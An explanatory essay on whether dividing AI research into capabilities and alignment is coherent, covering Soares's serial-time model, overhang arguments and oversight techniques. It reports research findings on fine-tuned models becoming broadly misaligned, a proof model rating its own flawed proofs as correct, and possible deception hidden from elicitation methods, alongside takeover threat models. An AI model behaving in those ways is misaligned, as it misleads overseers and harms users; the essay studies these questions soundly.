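# Capabilities Versus Alignment: Is This a Misleading Way to Divide AI Research, and What Could Replace It?

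## What the division says and what people use it for

People who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often divide technical research on it into capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and alignment research, which makes them do what people want. The terms come from researchers and forum writers concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Companies, funders and government advisers now use them too. Many people who use them picture two progress bars filling side by side, with disaster following if the capabilities bar fills first. Critics reply that much work advances both capabilities and alignment, that people disagree about which work belongs to which, and that neither kind of progress measures how safe people are.

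### Two properties of an AI system

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do across many tasks, regardless of who directs it or why. Its alignment is how closely its behaviour and goals match what its developers, its users or people at large intend. These groups can want different things, so a claim about alignment is vague unless someone specifies which group they mean.

A system can have a lot of one property and little of the other. A contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI with the make-up of a high-functioning sociopath. It could carry out complicated plans, do science and invent tools, with nothing in it that inclines people to compassion. Its owners would profit from it for as long as they could stop it from breaking free. The opposite case is a small chatbot that does its best to follow every instruction and gets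 most of them wrong. (Below some level the idea gives out, since a program that cannot register what anyone wants cannot be trying to provide it.)

Experimenters can make a real model somewhat more like the sociopath. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned capable language models (trained them briefly again) on computer code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to prompts unrelated to code. Neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational had this effect, which suggests that practice at writing bad code was not enough to cause the change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar case, in which fine-tuning the large model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0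 to 40.7 per cent and cut its mean alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Such training may also reduce a model's ability, but producing this drop in alignment did not require building a more or less powerful system.

Few people object to using "capabilities" and "alignment" to describe AI systems. Even Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), which criticizes how people use the two words, says they are useful for this purpose. Machine-learning researchers used to judge a model by the tasks it was trained for. People worried about AGI talked instead about general capabilities, with performance on many tasks rising roughly together, and Ngo thinks large language models proved them right.

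### From systems to research

The dispute begins when people use the same words to classify research. "Alignment research" then means work intended or expected mainly to improve alignment, and "capabilities research" means the same for capabilities. Intention and expectation can differ. A team may set out to make models safer and end up making them more useful.

Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. Good research tends to combine ideas from several fields in ways that become clear only as the work proceeds. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws that apply to everything on Earth. Even if alignment researchers could predict the effects perfectly, they would disagree about which ones are good, because they disagree about where the danger comes from. Those who think alignment is very difficult tend to regard most existing research as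 useless or harmful.

People disagree even about advances that look easy to classify. The contributor with the sociopath example listed several that belong to capabilities alone, including cheaper chips, software libraries for training models, and better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model as it learns). The person who opened the discussion disagreed about the chips, replying that GPT-4 gave users answers closer to what they wanted than GPT-3 did, mainly because of more computing power. On that view, chips improve alignment. The two agreed about what chips do but meant different things by "alignment".

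### Three senses of "alignment"

In the narrowest common usage, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its designer or user intends, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is still aligned in this sense. Reading dates more accurately would make it more capable but not more aligned.

Others use "alignment" to mean reliability at a task, regardless of the system's motive. The opening post of *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess system. Its programmers intend it to win, so a change that makes it win more often makes it both more capable and better aligned. In this sense of the word, most capabilities research is also alignment research.

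A third use of the division is about whether systems far more capable than people would keep safe goals. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that AI systems will at some point begin to work very well in domains far outside their training, and that their alignment will not carry over with their abilities. If so, good behavior in today's chatbots is weak evidence that those later systems would be safe. The writer who proposed the sociopath example similarly notes that GPT-4 could not have founded and run a company on its own but that some later system will be able to, and asks what that system will be trying to do.

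Peli Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem": reliability at a task, avoiding a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible, protecting human agency, teaching AI agents what people value, and getting good long-term outcomes for society. The first two account for a familiar dispute. Many mainstream AI researchers count steady gains in reliability as alignment work, while people at the core of the AI-risk community dismiss the same gains as capabilities research under a safety label. Grietzer advises both sides to state how they think progress on reliability affects the chance of takeover, because evidence could bear on that question but not on a dispute over a word.

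People also disagree about whose wishes count. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* separates making an AI do what its maker or user intends, good or bad, from choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. An AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is fully aligned by the first definition but badly misaligned by the second. Informal Twitter polls reported in the piece found people about evenly divided over which of the two "alignment" means.

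### The two-bar picture

People who hold the two-bar picture believe, roughly, that capabilities and alignment are two research programmes running at once, and that everyone dies if capabilities finishes first. They think capabilities is the easier technical problem, so it will finish first unless something changes. The more cautious among them place the capabilities finish line at the first AI able to cause a catastrophe on that scale, and the alignment finish line at knowing how to align that particular AI. They add that reaching the alignment finish line first is necessary but not sufficient, because later systems will be more powerful still and alignment will have to keep up.

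The picture contains four assumptions:

- each property has a single scale;
- each scale has a finish line;
- the bars are independent, so that work on one leaves the other where it was;
- the order is fixed, with alignment first.

A single scale suits capabilities better than alignment. If performance on many tasks rises roughly together, one scale is a fair summary of it. Measures of alignment can move in different directions, as they did in the Llama experiment. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers and scored 56.3 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty. After fine-tuning, the experimenters "steered" it by altering its internal activity along a direction associated with honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that, under one steering method, honesty rose to 79.4 per cent while 24.2 per cent of answers were still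 misaligned. The steered model was more honest than the original but gave many more misaligned answers, so a single scale cannot rank the two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a benchmark that breaks this kind of misalignment into parts. It points out that experimenters kept finding new ways to induce the problem while reusing the original evaluation.

It is hard to say what would count as solving alignment. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* rejects a low standard, on which it would be enough to get an AGI to perform one very demanding task with a less than 50% chance that it kills everyone. It also doesn't require confidence that a solution would work for the most intelligent AI physically possible. A solution lies somewhere between these standards, and people who place it differently will judge the same progress differently. *Why solving alignment is likely a category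 mistake* doubts that there is a point at which alignment is solved, and compares hoping for a final solution to waiting for a paper that settles geopolitical stability.

Critics most often attack the assumption that capabilities and alignment are independent, and few supporters of the division would defend it without exceptions. Supporters put alignment first because solving it too early does no harm, whereas reaching dangerous capabilities too early may be fatal. This holds even if, as critics say, nobody knows which problem is easier. People do dispute whether alignment can be finished first, without capable systems to experiment on. Supporters reply in part that some alignment research takes years of sequential work, however many people join in.

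### What people decide with it

People also use the division to choose jobs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, endorses a rule of thumb against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. Alignment research inside a company may also speed up progress, but 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of it still lowers risk on balance. Among capabilities jobs, building ever larger models probably speeds up progress most. Adapting finished models and building applications does so less, though good products attract investment that pays for faster progress later.

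In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, informed people differ widely on whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people, and 11 replied. One thought that a junior employee's gain in skill probably does more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. Another told readers to find a company that neither pushes the frontier nor publishes, or else not to work.

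That second answer concerns publication as much as jobs. "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," the same expert wrote. A different respondent would allow capabilities research only if a team did it in strict privacy and could recognise an unsafe system and hold it back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the theory of idealised agents to help with alignment, but according to Ngo it kept that work secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

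Funders use the division to set budgets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for public and private investment in safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Its case for cooperation relies on the same division, because companies and countries often compete over capabilities but often share an interest in research on managing the risks. The document also says that progress on the reliability and security of AI agents enables innovation as much as it protects against harm, so some of the money it asks for would speed up the adoption of AI.

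Regulation requires a sharper distinction between capabilities and alignment than any other use of the division. 80,000 Hours notes that people who reject all work that accelerates AI may also favour a pause on advancing it until the world has a plan for safety. To enforce a pause that spared alignment research, officials would have to tell permitted experiments from forbidden ones, often in the same building and sometimes in the work of the same person. Their definition would also have to withstand challenges from companies, which would have a strong incentive to call their work alignment. Someone choosing a job can use a vaguer definition and ask a few colleagues about the hard cases.

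### The headcount

A 2023 comparison of about 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning did much to make the division vivid. The 100,000 was a rough extrapolation from the 30,000 people who attended the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. The 300 was a generous count of people working full-time on technical safety, and it is now out of date. Organisations in technical AI safety had about 600 full-time staff by 2025, not counting researchers elsewhere who do similar work under another name.

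Ngo objects to what gets counted on the capabilities side of the ratio. Most machine-learning research improves performance in a fairly narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far beyond it. Ngo calls this applications research and says that, for people concerned about AGI, it counts as neither alignment nor capabilities. Ngo therefore considers comparisons that put all of it on the capabilities side "very misleading". Similarly, one of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours says that most academic machine learning does not address the bottlenecks to AGI, such as the efficiency of training large models.

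The objection is a good reason to reject the figure of 300 to 1, though Ngo offers no other figure. It does not show that the two sides were ever close to equal. In 2023 OpenAI, a company whose stated aim was AGI, had around seven researchers on its team for aligning systems more capable than people, out of roughly 400 employees. This comparison is also crude, because not all of the 400 did research and others at the company worked on safety, but applications research elsewhere does not account for the gap.

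### Where people stand

The strictest position refuses any line of research that adds to capabilities. *My simple model for alignment vs capability* describes this as a demand for an infinite ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress, and disagrees with it. Its model instead compares the total number of ways to make progress on each. If there are 10 ways forward on alignment and 100 on capabilities, a project that opens one more on alignment and two more on capabilities changes the ratio from 10:100 to 11:102. The strict position would forbid this project even though it slightly improves the ratio.

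80,000 Hours keeps the division as a rule of thumb with exceptions. One expert it consulted for *Anonymous advice* thinks the distinction makes sense in the abstract and is useful to large funders, but is so hard to draw in practice that it often shouldn't guide action. Another thinks you can't learn much from the label "capabilities" about whether a project is good or bad, and would instead ask how the project affects when AGI arrives, the risk of misalignment, and alignment research itself.

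Other critics want to change the terms or their definitions. Grietzer would stop speaking of a single alignment problem and give equal attention to the institutions that build and use AI. Ngo proposed in 2024 to keep both terms and define them by the aims and methods of the research, but has since grown more doubtful. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) lists "alignment research" among concepts so vague or confused that they make it hard to think clearly about AGI.

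## The case for keeping the two apart

The case begins with an asymmetry: solving alignment too early is safe, but developing dangerous capabilities too early may leave no chance to correct the mistake. In a forum debate, even a critic who insisted that nobody knows which problem is harder accepted this without argument. While people are unsure which problem will take longer, they have reason to hold back from work that advances capabilities without greatly advancing alignment.

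The asymmetry does not indicate how large that gain would have to be. It also does not help a researcher who cannot tell the two kinds of work apart.

### A stricter sense of "alignment"

*Alignment and capabilities* treats the line between the two as fuzzy. A reader on a second forum, where the same question was posted, replied that it looks fuzzy only because people now use "alignment" loosely. The people who coined the term feared human extinction and wanted methods that would keep working after an AI system became much more capable than people and their institutions. The reader argued that people were safe from AlphaZero and GPT-4 only because neither system was capable enough to threaten them. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it does not know that it runs on a computer that somebody could switch off. GPT-4 knows a great deal about the world, but its plans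 often contain a serious flaw.

The first writer replied that researchers had proposed RLHF and similar techniques as alignment methods, and that these had also made models more useful. The other person cited MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that every such technique he knows of stops working once a system becomes capable enough. If Yudkowsky is right, RLHF was never alignment research in the strict sense, so it is not an example of work that advances both alignment and capabilities.

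This definition is clear, but sorting research by it is still hard. No system yet far exceeds human institutions, so researchers can't test which methods would still work on one. They have to forecast, and they disagree. One defender of the two-bar picture avoids this problem by proposing a rule based on what researchers do instead of what their work achieves. People would think hard about alignment together, and train no models with billions of parameters, until most professional researchers agreed on a rough design that was more likely to help people than to kill them. This might take decades. Outsiders could check whether a team was following the rule, but it would forbid much of today's alignment research, which involves training large models.

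### Soares's toy model

A researcher who can perfectly distinguish alignment work from capabilities work may still think a project that advances both is worthwhile if it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this defence in *A note about differential technological development*. He thinks most such projects do more harm than good because they use up serial research time, which is the calendar time that research needs no matter how many people work on it, since each step depends on the one before.

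Suppose, he says, that AGI is 26 years away and that aligning it takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

If nothing changes, the field succeeds with a year to spare. Researchers start the four slow pieces today, finish them in year 25, and complete the fast pieces in the meantime. Now suppose a mixed project completes all 900 person-years of fast research but brings AGI forward by two years, to year 24. Each slow piece still needs another year at that point, so the field fails despite having done 996 of the 1,000 person-years.

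So Soares is not persuaded when people defend a project by saying it yields two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. In the toy case, the project gains 450 person-years of alignment research for each calendar year it loses, and the outcome is still fatal because none of that research shortens a slow piece. He suspects that people who make this argument are usually giving up serial time to get parallel research, of which there was already going to be enough. The same objection applies to *My simple model for alignment vs capability*, which only counts the ways forward on each side, when it also matters which one a project opens. Any rule for when a mixed project's alignment progress makes up for its capabilities progress must specify which kind of alignment progress it counts.

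Soares's rule of thumb is that research is more parallel the closer it stays to the behaviour of existing systems, because many people can observe a model at once. Research that needs the right concepts is more serial. He thinks it is hard to get something like general relativity unless a researcher goes away for several years to rebuild the ideas. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, until a later generation that was trained in those concepts, but is young enough to see past them, replaces them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of frantic work by a huge field will not be enough.

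He has also said that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to pursue their own directions, so a team four times the size does not finish in a quarter of the time. This is weaker evidence, because people may choose different directions when a field is young and nobody yet knows which is right. In that case, having more people try different ones helps.

### What the result depends on

The loss in the original example, which Soares calls "a death sentence", is fatal only because the research would finish very close to the date when AGI arrives. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm in this model, and if it were 20 years away, the field would fail anyway. Nobody knows the date, so it is more useful to ask how likely the loss is to make the difference. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 60 years from now. The slow research then has a 70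 per cent chance of finishing in time. Bringing every possible date forward by two years lowers this to 66 per cent. Four percentage points is a lot to lose when human survival is at stake, but a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for it.

In the model, gains elsewhere can't help because the field always finishes the fast research. Soares's own figures give some reason to doubt this. He says a more realistic way to get the 900 person-years is for 1,800 people to work for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 person-years of work. The roughly 600 people at technical AI safety organisations in 2025 would need 30 years to do it, which is longer than the slow pieces take. The field will probably keep growing, and Soares offered the numbers only as an illustration. Still, a project that contributed a lot of parallel research might matter.

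One commenter on Soares's note asked whether building AGI also has parts that are slow to complete. If so, only work on those parts would make AGI arrive sooner, and a mixed project that did fast capabilities research would do little harm. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks few slow parts remain, and that people can therefore reach AGI without any new insight into intelligence. Events have supported that view. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) observes that AGI is now much closer and that nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence along the way.

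The assumption most open to question is that success requires a comprehensive theory. A second commenter thinks a "craft" of alignment might be enough, with methods that nobody fully understands but that work on present systems and the next ones. People could then use each aligned system to help align its successor, as long as the craft stayed ahead. If such systems can do research faster than people, the slow pieces may not take 25 years either. A third commenter pointed out that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when many people join in, as in wartime. The reply was that engineers can only help once somebody has a framework for them to build on, and that alignment has none.

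That reply was fair for the strict sense of "alignment". Whether it settles the question depends on how suddenly AI systems become dangerous, since a craft is of little use if the next system is far more capable than the last. Soares gives no evidence for the figure of 25 years, saying only that it feels optimistic to him, but his point about ratios doesn't depend on it. If any necessary part of alignment research is slow and can't be sped up, then adding up units of progress leaves out the time that part takes.

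### Theoretical work and MIRI's secrecy

Soares does not condemn every piece of alignment research that might advance capabilities. He is more lenient towards the theory of idealised agents, for four reasons:

- progress in it is more serial than most of what the field produces;
- if it succeeded so well that it boosted capabilities, it would probably have brought a large gain in alignment too;
- the people who do it are not in the habit of publishing record-breaking results, and would be more likely to hold one back;
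- mainstream researchers are looking elsewhere, so if a result leaked they would be slower to pick it up.

Only the first two concern the research itself. The others are about who does it and who is watching, and they would no longer apply if theory became fashionable. Soares also concedes that if unusual research shortens the time to AGI at all, it is more likely to shorten it by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. The exemption covers the kind of work his own organisation is known for, but he does not expect that work to succeed, and he wants theorists to be as careful as anyone about publishing.

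MIRI had already adopted a policy of this kind. *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. According to *2018 in review* (2019), the policy covered MIRI's research overall. Avoiding capabilities externalities was one of several reasons for the policy, though people often cite it as a sacrifice made for that purpose. MIRI also thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and its researchers would work faster if they did not have to explain themselves.

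MIRI thought its research might produce results like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI would want to share results like that as widely as possible. The results might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI could not tell beforehand which kind of result it would get, and thought that five or ten years might pass before anyone saw where an idea led. It therefore regarded many ideas near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

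Staff reported that this uncertainty made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through. They thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Under the policy, they could have an idea first and judge its safety later. MIRI expected the policy to weaken recruitment, reduce feedback from outsiders and make it harder to raise money.

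Others who kept quiet report similar problems. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Ngo's essay, recalls that at a retreat in early 2023, the ACS research group in Prague discussed letting language models write out their thoughts and building software that would let them act. Because these looked like easy gains in capabilities, the group wrote nothing about them. Kulveit says that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group then had trouble keeping staff and finding funds. Another commenter had urged the research collective EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before it answers. The commenter is now unsure that the silence made any difference.

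MIRI's policy shows that people can take the division seriously even when they can't tell which side of it their own ideas fall on. They can keep everything private until they know more, which keeps them from publishing an idea that later proves dangerous. But this also withholds ideas that are harmless and useful, and it delays the dangerous ones only until somebody else has them.

### Waiting for capable systems to study

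The objection to putting alignment first is that researchers may be unable to finish it without capable AI systems to experiment on. One critic compares a ban on all AI experiments to asking medieval theologians to work out physics by thought alone. Some findings are unavailable below a certain level of capability, and a commenter on Soares's note gives an example from interpretability. People can mostly make sense of the patterns that individual parts respond to in large image-recognition networks trained on varied photographs, but not in small ones trained on handwritten digits.

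Soares imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who goes further and proposes building AI to the brink of danger, then pausing. By then, the researcher argues, the best minds would be interested, money would be available, and there would be a real misaligned system to study. Soares doubts the pause would last. Several groups would make the same discoveries at about the same time, much of the knowledge would already be public, thieves could steal the rest, and excited people would convince themselves it was fine to continue. Even if many more researchers joined, they could not shorten the part of the work that has to be done in sequence.

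Researchers do need experiments, but that need does not justify advancing capabilities without limit. The same interpretability commenter says the question is which level of capability teaches researchers the most for the serial time it uses up. The answer changes over time. Researchers now have models that misbehave in serious and instructive ways, so the lack of anything to study is a weaker reason to speed up than it was when Soares wrote.

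Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argues that time close to the danger is worth much more than time now. As the risks become immediate, more people and money go into safety, and the research becomes more useful because the systems under study resemble the dangerous ones. He guesses that most of the safety community's present work has less than a tenth of the value of work done closer to a catastrophe. He also thinks that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. He finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the dangerous systems forward by only half a year. In that case, the world loses a year now but regains half a year near the end, and the trade breaks even if late years are worth twice as much as early ones.

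Christiano's figures reduce the loss in Soares's toy case from two years to one. AGI arrives after 25 years, and researchers finish the slow pieces just in time. But the two disagree about more than arithmetic, because if each step of the research has to wait for the last, an early year is worth as much as a late one, no matter how many people join at the end. Christiano thinks faster capabilities progress was probably beneficial until about GPT-3 (2020) and probably harmful on balance after that, though less harmful than people assume.

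People also disagree about how much late time there will be. One commenter on Soares's note would most like to lengthen the interval between when people understand roughly how AGI will work and when a strongly superhuman system arrives. The commenter guesses that each doubling of that interval is worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the whole future. Another replied that the interval is probably negative, because people will build such a system before they understand it.

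Even if Christiano is right about the value of late time, that value can be a reason for restraint, as a commenter on Ngo's essay argues. AI companies are motivated to solve problems that they can see, and they will have about the same number of months to work on those problems whenever they appear, so solving them early gains little. People can still affect how many calendar years they spend beforehand on the obscure problems that no company has a reason to tackle. One reply is that this works only if a visible problem makes the whole world stop until someone solves it, and a problem can be obvious enough to interest a company long before it is obvious enough to do that. The reply is correct, but the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that people who work on visible problems change the outcome less than they think, because someone else would have got to those problems.

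### The overhang argument

Christiano's half-year offset rests on the idea of an overhang. If people neglect some way of making AI more capable, the potential builds up, and someone may later exploit it all at once. Christiano compares weak, underfunded AI agents to "dry tinder". He expects investment to surge once people see what such agents can do, and would rather it came early and gradually. Likewise, he would prefer that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can jump further.

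Whether slower progress later offsets an early push depends on what drives progress. Suppose that the speed of progress at any moment depends only on how capable AI already is. The simplest example is exponential growth, dC/dt = kC, where C is capability and k is a constant. A discovery that multiplies C by m then brings every later milestone forward by (ln m)/k years, which is the time the field would have needed to make the same gain without it. An early push of one year therefore makes every later milestone arrive one year sooner. Christiano expects a smaller shift because he thinks that other inputs, such as computing power and trained staff, grow partly on their own schedule. The shift would be more than a year if impressive AI systems drew in money and people that would otherwise have come later.

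Ngo thinks the overhang argument has failed. People who used it picked an input to speed up and assumed that some other input would hold progress back. But different people were speeding up different inputs: algorithms, investment, public awareness of what AI could do, and even visas for AI researchers. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whichever input people concerned with safety haven't yet decided to work on.

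The best candidate for a real limit was hardware, since chip factories take years to build. Here Ngo points to the scale of the response. Investment in AI accounted for 39 per cent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued in Ngo's presence that faster progress on algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have built the overhang up again. Ngo adds that many safety researchers, Christiano among them, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If that is coming, the people who hurried progress along to use up spare hardware were bringing it closer. (Ngo does not expect it, and is pointing out an inconsistency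 in the views of those who do.)

A commenter objected that Ngo had attacked the wrong version of the argument. The actual claim, the commenter said, was that faster progress now would make progress slower at a given level of capability, because the world would reach that level with fewer chips. Everybody already agreed that it would also bring dangerous systems sooner. The claim covers a software-only singularity too, since that would run more slowly on less hardware. The reply was that AI systems will probably start improving themselves during the steepest part of the boom in chip investment, so the attempt to use up the overhang came at close to the worst possible time.

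The commenter's version holds as long as early AI progress doesn't increase the supply of hardware. The commenter conceded that impressive systems might attract investment in chips and so undermine it, and the spending figures suggest that this has happened. Sam Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic and defends most of Christiano's other reasoning, says that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Without them, Christiano can no longer count on regaining half a year later, so speeding up AI by a year early on takes away close to a full year at the end, when he says time is most valuable. Early AI progress may still have done good in other ways, and Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. But anyone defending a capabilities advance today needs a better reason than that it will slow progress later.

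## The case that the two cannot be separated

Putting alignment first only makes sense if people can advance alignment while holding capabilities back. Many critics say they can't, but they mean different things by it. Some define alignment so broadly that making a system better at its job also makes it better aligned. Others point to techniques developed for safety that also make AI more capable. Still others say that each kind of work depends on the other, because alignment researchers need capable models to study and capable models are of little use until they do what people ask. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

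### Overlap by definition

As in the chess example, if alignment is defined broadly enough, every gain in performance counts as a gain in alignment. The reasoning is valid, but it depends only on the definition and would hold whatever researchers found out about AI. Likewise, if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI system more useful to a person or a company, then alignment research is a small part of capabilities research.

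Neither definition helps people think about danger. Under the broad definition of alignment, the sociopathic AI imagined earlier is well aligned until it escapes, and any improvement in its planning counts as alignment progress. People worried about such a system still need a word for what is wrong with it.

The argument does point to a practical difficulty. When an assistant fails to do what someone asked, an observer often can't tell whether it was unable to or wasn't trying. But difficulty in diagnosing a failure doesn't show that the two causes are the same.

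### Checking work that people cannot easily check

The claim about techniques is stronger, and scalable oversight is the best example. It covers methods, often AI-assisted, for judging AI work that people can't easily judge unaided. Ngo's *Defining alignment research* cites a finding that AI critics caught hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". People can use such a critic to notice when a model has gone wrong. Developers can also use it to remove bad training examples or to grade a new model's answers during training.

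Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used one verifier in several of these ways in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They wanted a model that could write sound proofs. Rewarding correct final answers was not enough, because flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. So they trained the verifier on a sample of proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for listing each proof's faults and predicting its score.

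This left a loophole, since the verifier could predict the right score for a bad proof and make up the faults. The team closed it with a "meta-verifier", another model that checked whether the faults were real, and multiplied its mark into the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores. (The meta-verifier awarded those quality marks itself, so they are not an independent test.)

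The verifier then graded a model that wrote proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team ran the verifier many times on each proof, had the meta-verifier confirm any faults, and used the results as new training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

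That was a large gain in capability by the standards of 2025. The gain in alignment was much narrower. When asked to assess its own work, the proof-writing model tended to rate its proofs as correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. After the team rewarded it for reporting faults, it typically identified the real gaps in its proofs when it had not fully solved a problem. This is a useful kind of honesty, but the experiments tested it only in mathematics.

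Checking can sometimes improve without a better checker. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models to find faulty steps in a chain of reasoning, using labels from another model that could not see the correct answers. When the labelling model checked each solution several times instead of once, and its verdicts on each step were combined, the trained model's F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 61.8 to 65.1. Using a larger labelling model that could see the answers gave a score only 1.3 points higher.

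Even a model that checks its own work can find errors it made the first time. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this to several advantages of checking. For example, comparing separate attempts reveals disagreements, and a checker can focus entirely on one doubtful claim and look up its source. Each advantage helps an overseer catch mistakes and helps the system give better answers. It is hard to see how anyone could get one benefit from this kind of oversight without the other.

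### Reading and steering a model's internal activity

Interpretability also has two uses, but they are easier to separate. On the safety side, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which signals inside a model predicted whether a claim was true even when the text was misleading. Researchers can also use signals like these to steer a model, as they did in the Llama experiment.

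"Thinking" models reason at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to find out what these models learn that the base models they came from lack. They sorted the sentences in the thinking models' reasoning by the internal activity behind them, into 5 to 15 categories such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they found a vector that produced that kind of reasoning when added to the base model's activity.

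They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token (a word or part of a word), the thinking model's activity determined which vector to apply. When the thinking model had been trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base and thinking models on mathematics problems, while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. When it had been trained to imitate another model's reasoning, they closed 11 per cent of the gap.

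This is a real gain in the base models' capabilities, but nobody could have used it to get ahead, because the hybrid needs a finished thinking model to guide it. *RealControlBench* (2026) lists other steering methods that improved reasoning, including one that raised performance in mathematics without changing the model's parameters.

Venhoff and colleagues did not test whether steering improves safety. The evidence that it can comes from other work, such as the Llama experiment, in which steering made the model more honest. Steering has therefore improved both capabilities and safety, but in different experiments and with different vectors. Finding a vector for honesty does not also produce one for backtracking in mathematics. Because both uses rely on the same general method, publishing the method advances both, while applying it may advance only one.

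### Drawing out hidden knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting information that a model may contain but that does not appear in its answers. For safety, the aim is to find out what information a model contains about a situation, even if its training led it to give people a different answer. Ngo points out that the same methods could also yield useful facts, such as what AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has learned about how proteins fold.

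Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to train models on their own judgements, without labels from people. Their method searches for a set of labels, D, with a high score on

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and α sets the relative weight of P and I. The search starts from a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

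On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained this way reached 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.0 per cent when trained on correct labels. It also outperformed people at telling a man's blog post from a woman's, choosing correctly about 80 per cent of the time, while human annotators did so about 60 per cent of the time.

The researchers then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and compared it with one trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The method therefore affected both alignment and capabilities, but in opposite directions relative to training on human labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two always improve together.

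The safety score came from another model's ratings of answers to fixed prompts, and it does not show that the method would expose deception. The method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers decided to prefer poems that mention the sun and used the method to label the better poem, its labels were no more accurate than chance. If a model had learned to mislead people, its most prominent concept might be what people would believe instead of what is true, but the experiments did not test this possibility.

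### Whether each side depends on the other

AI companies have long said that safety research needs capable models. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that it was "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In the next sentence, he wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Tracking that ratio requires distinguishing the two, so his statement makes more sense as a claim that they depend on each other than as a claim that they are the same.

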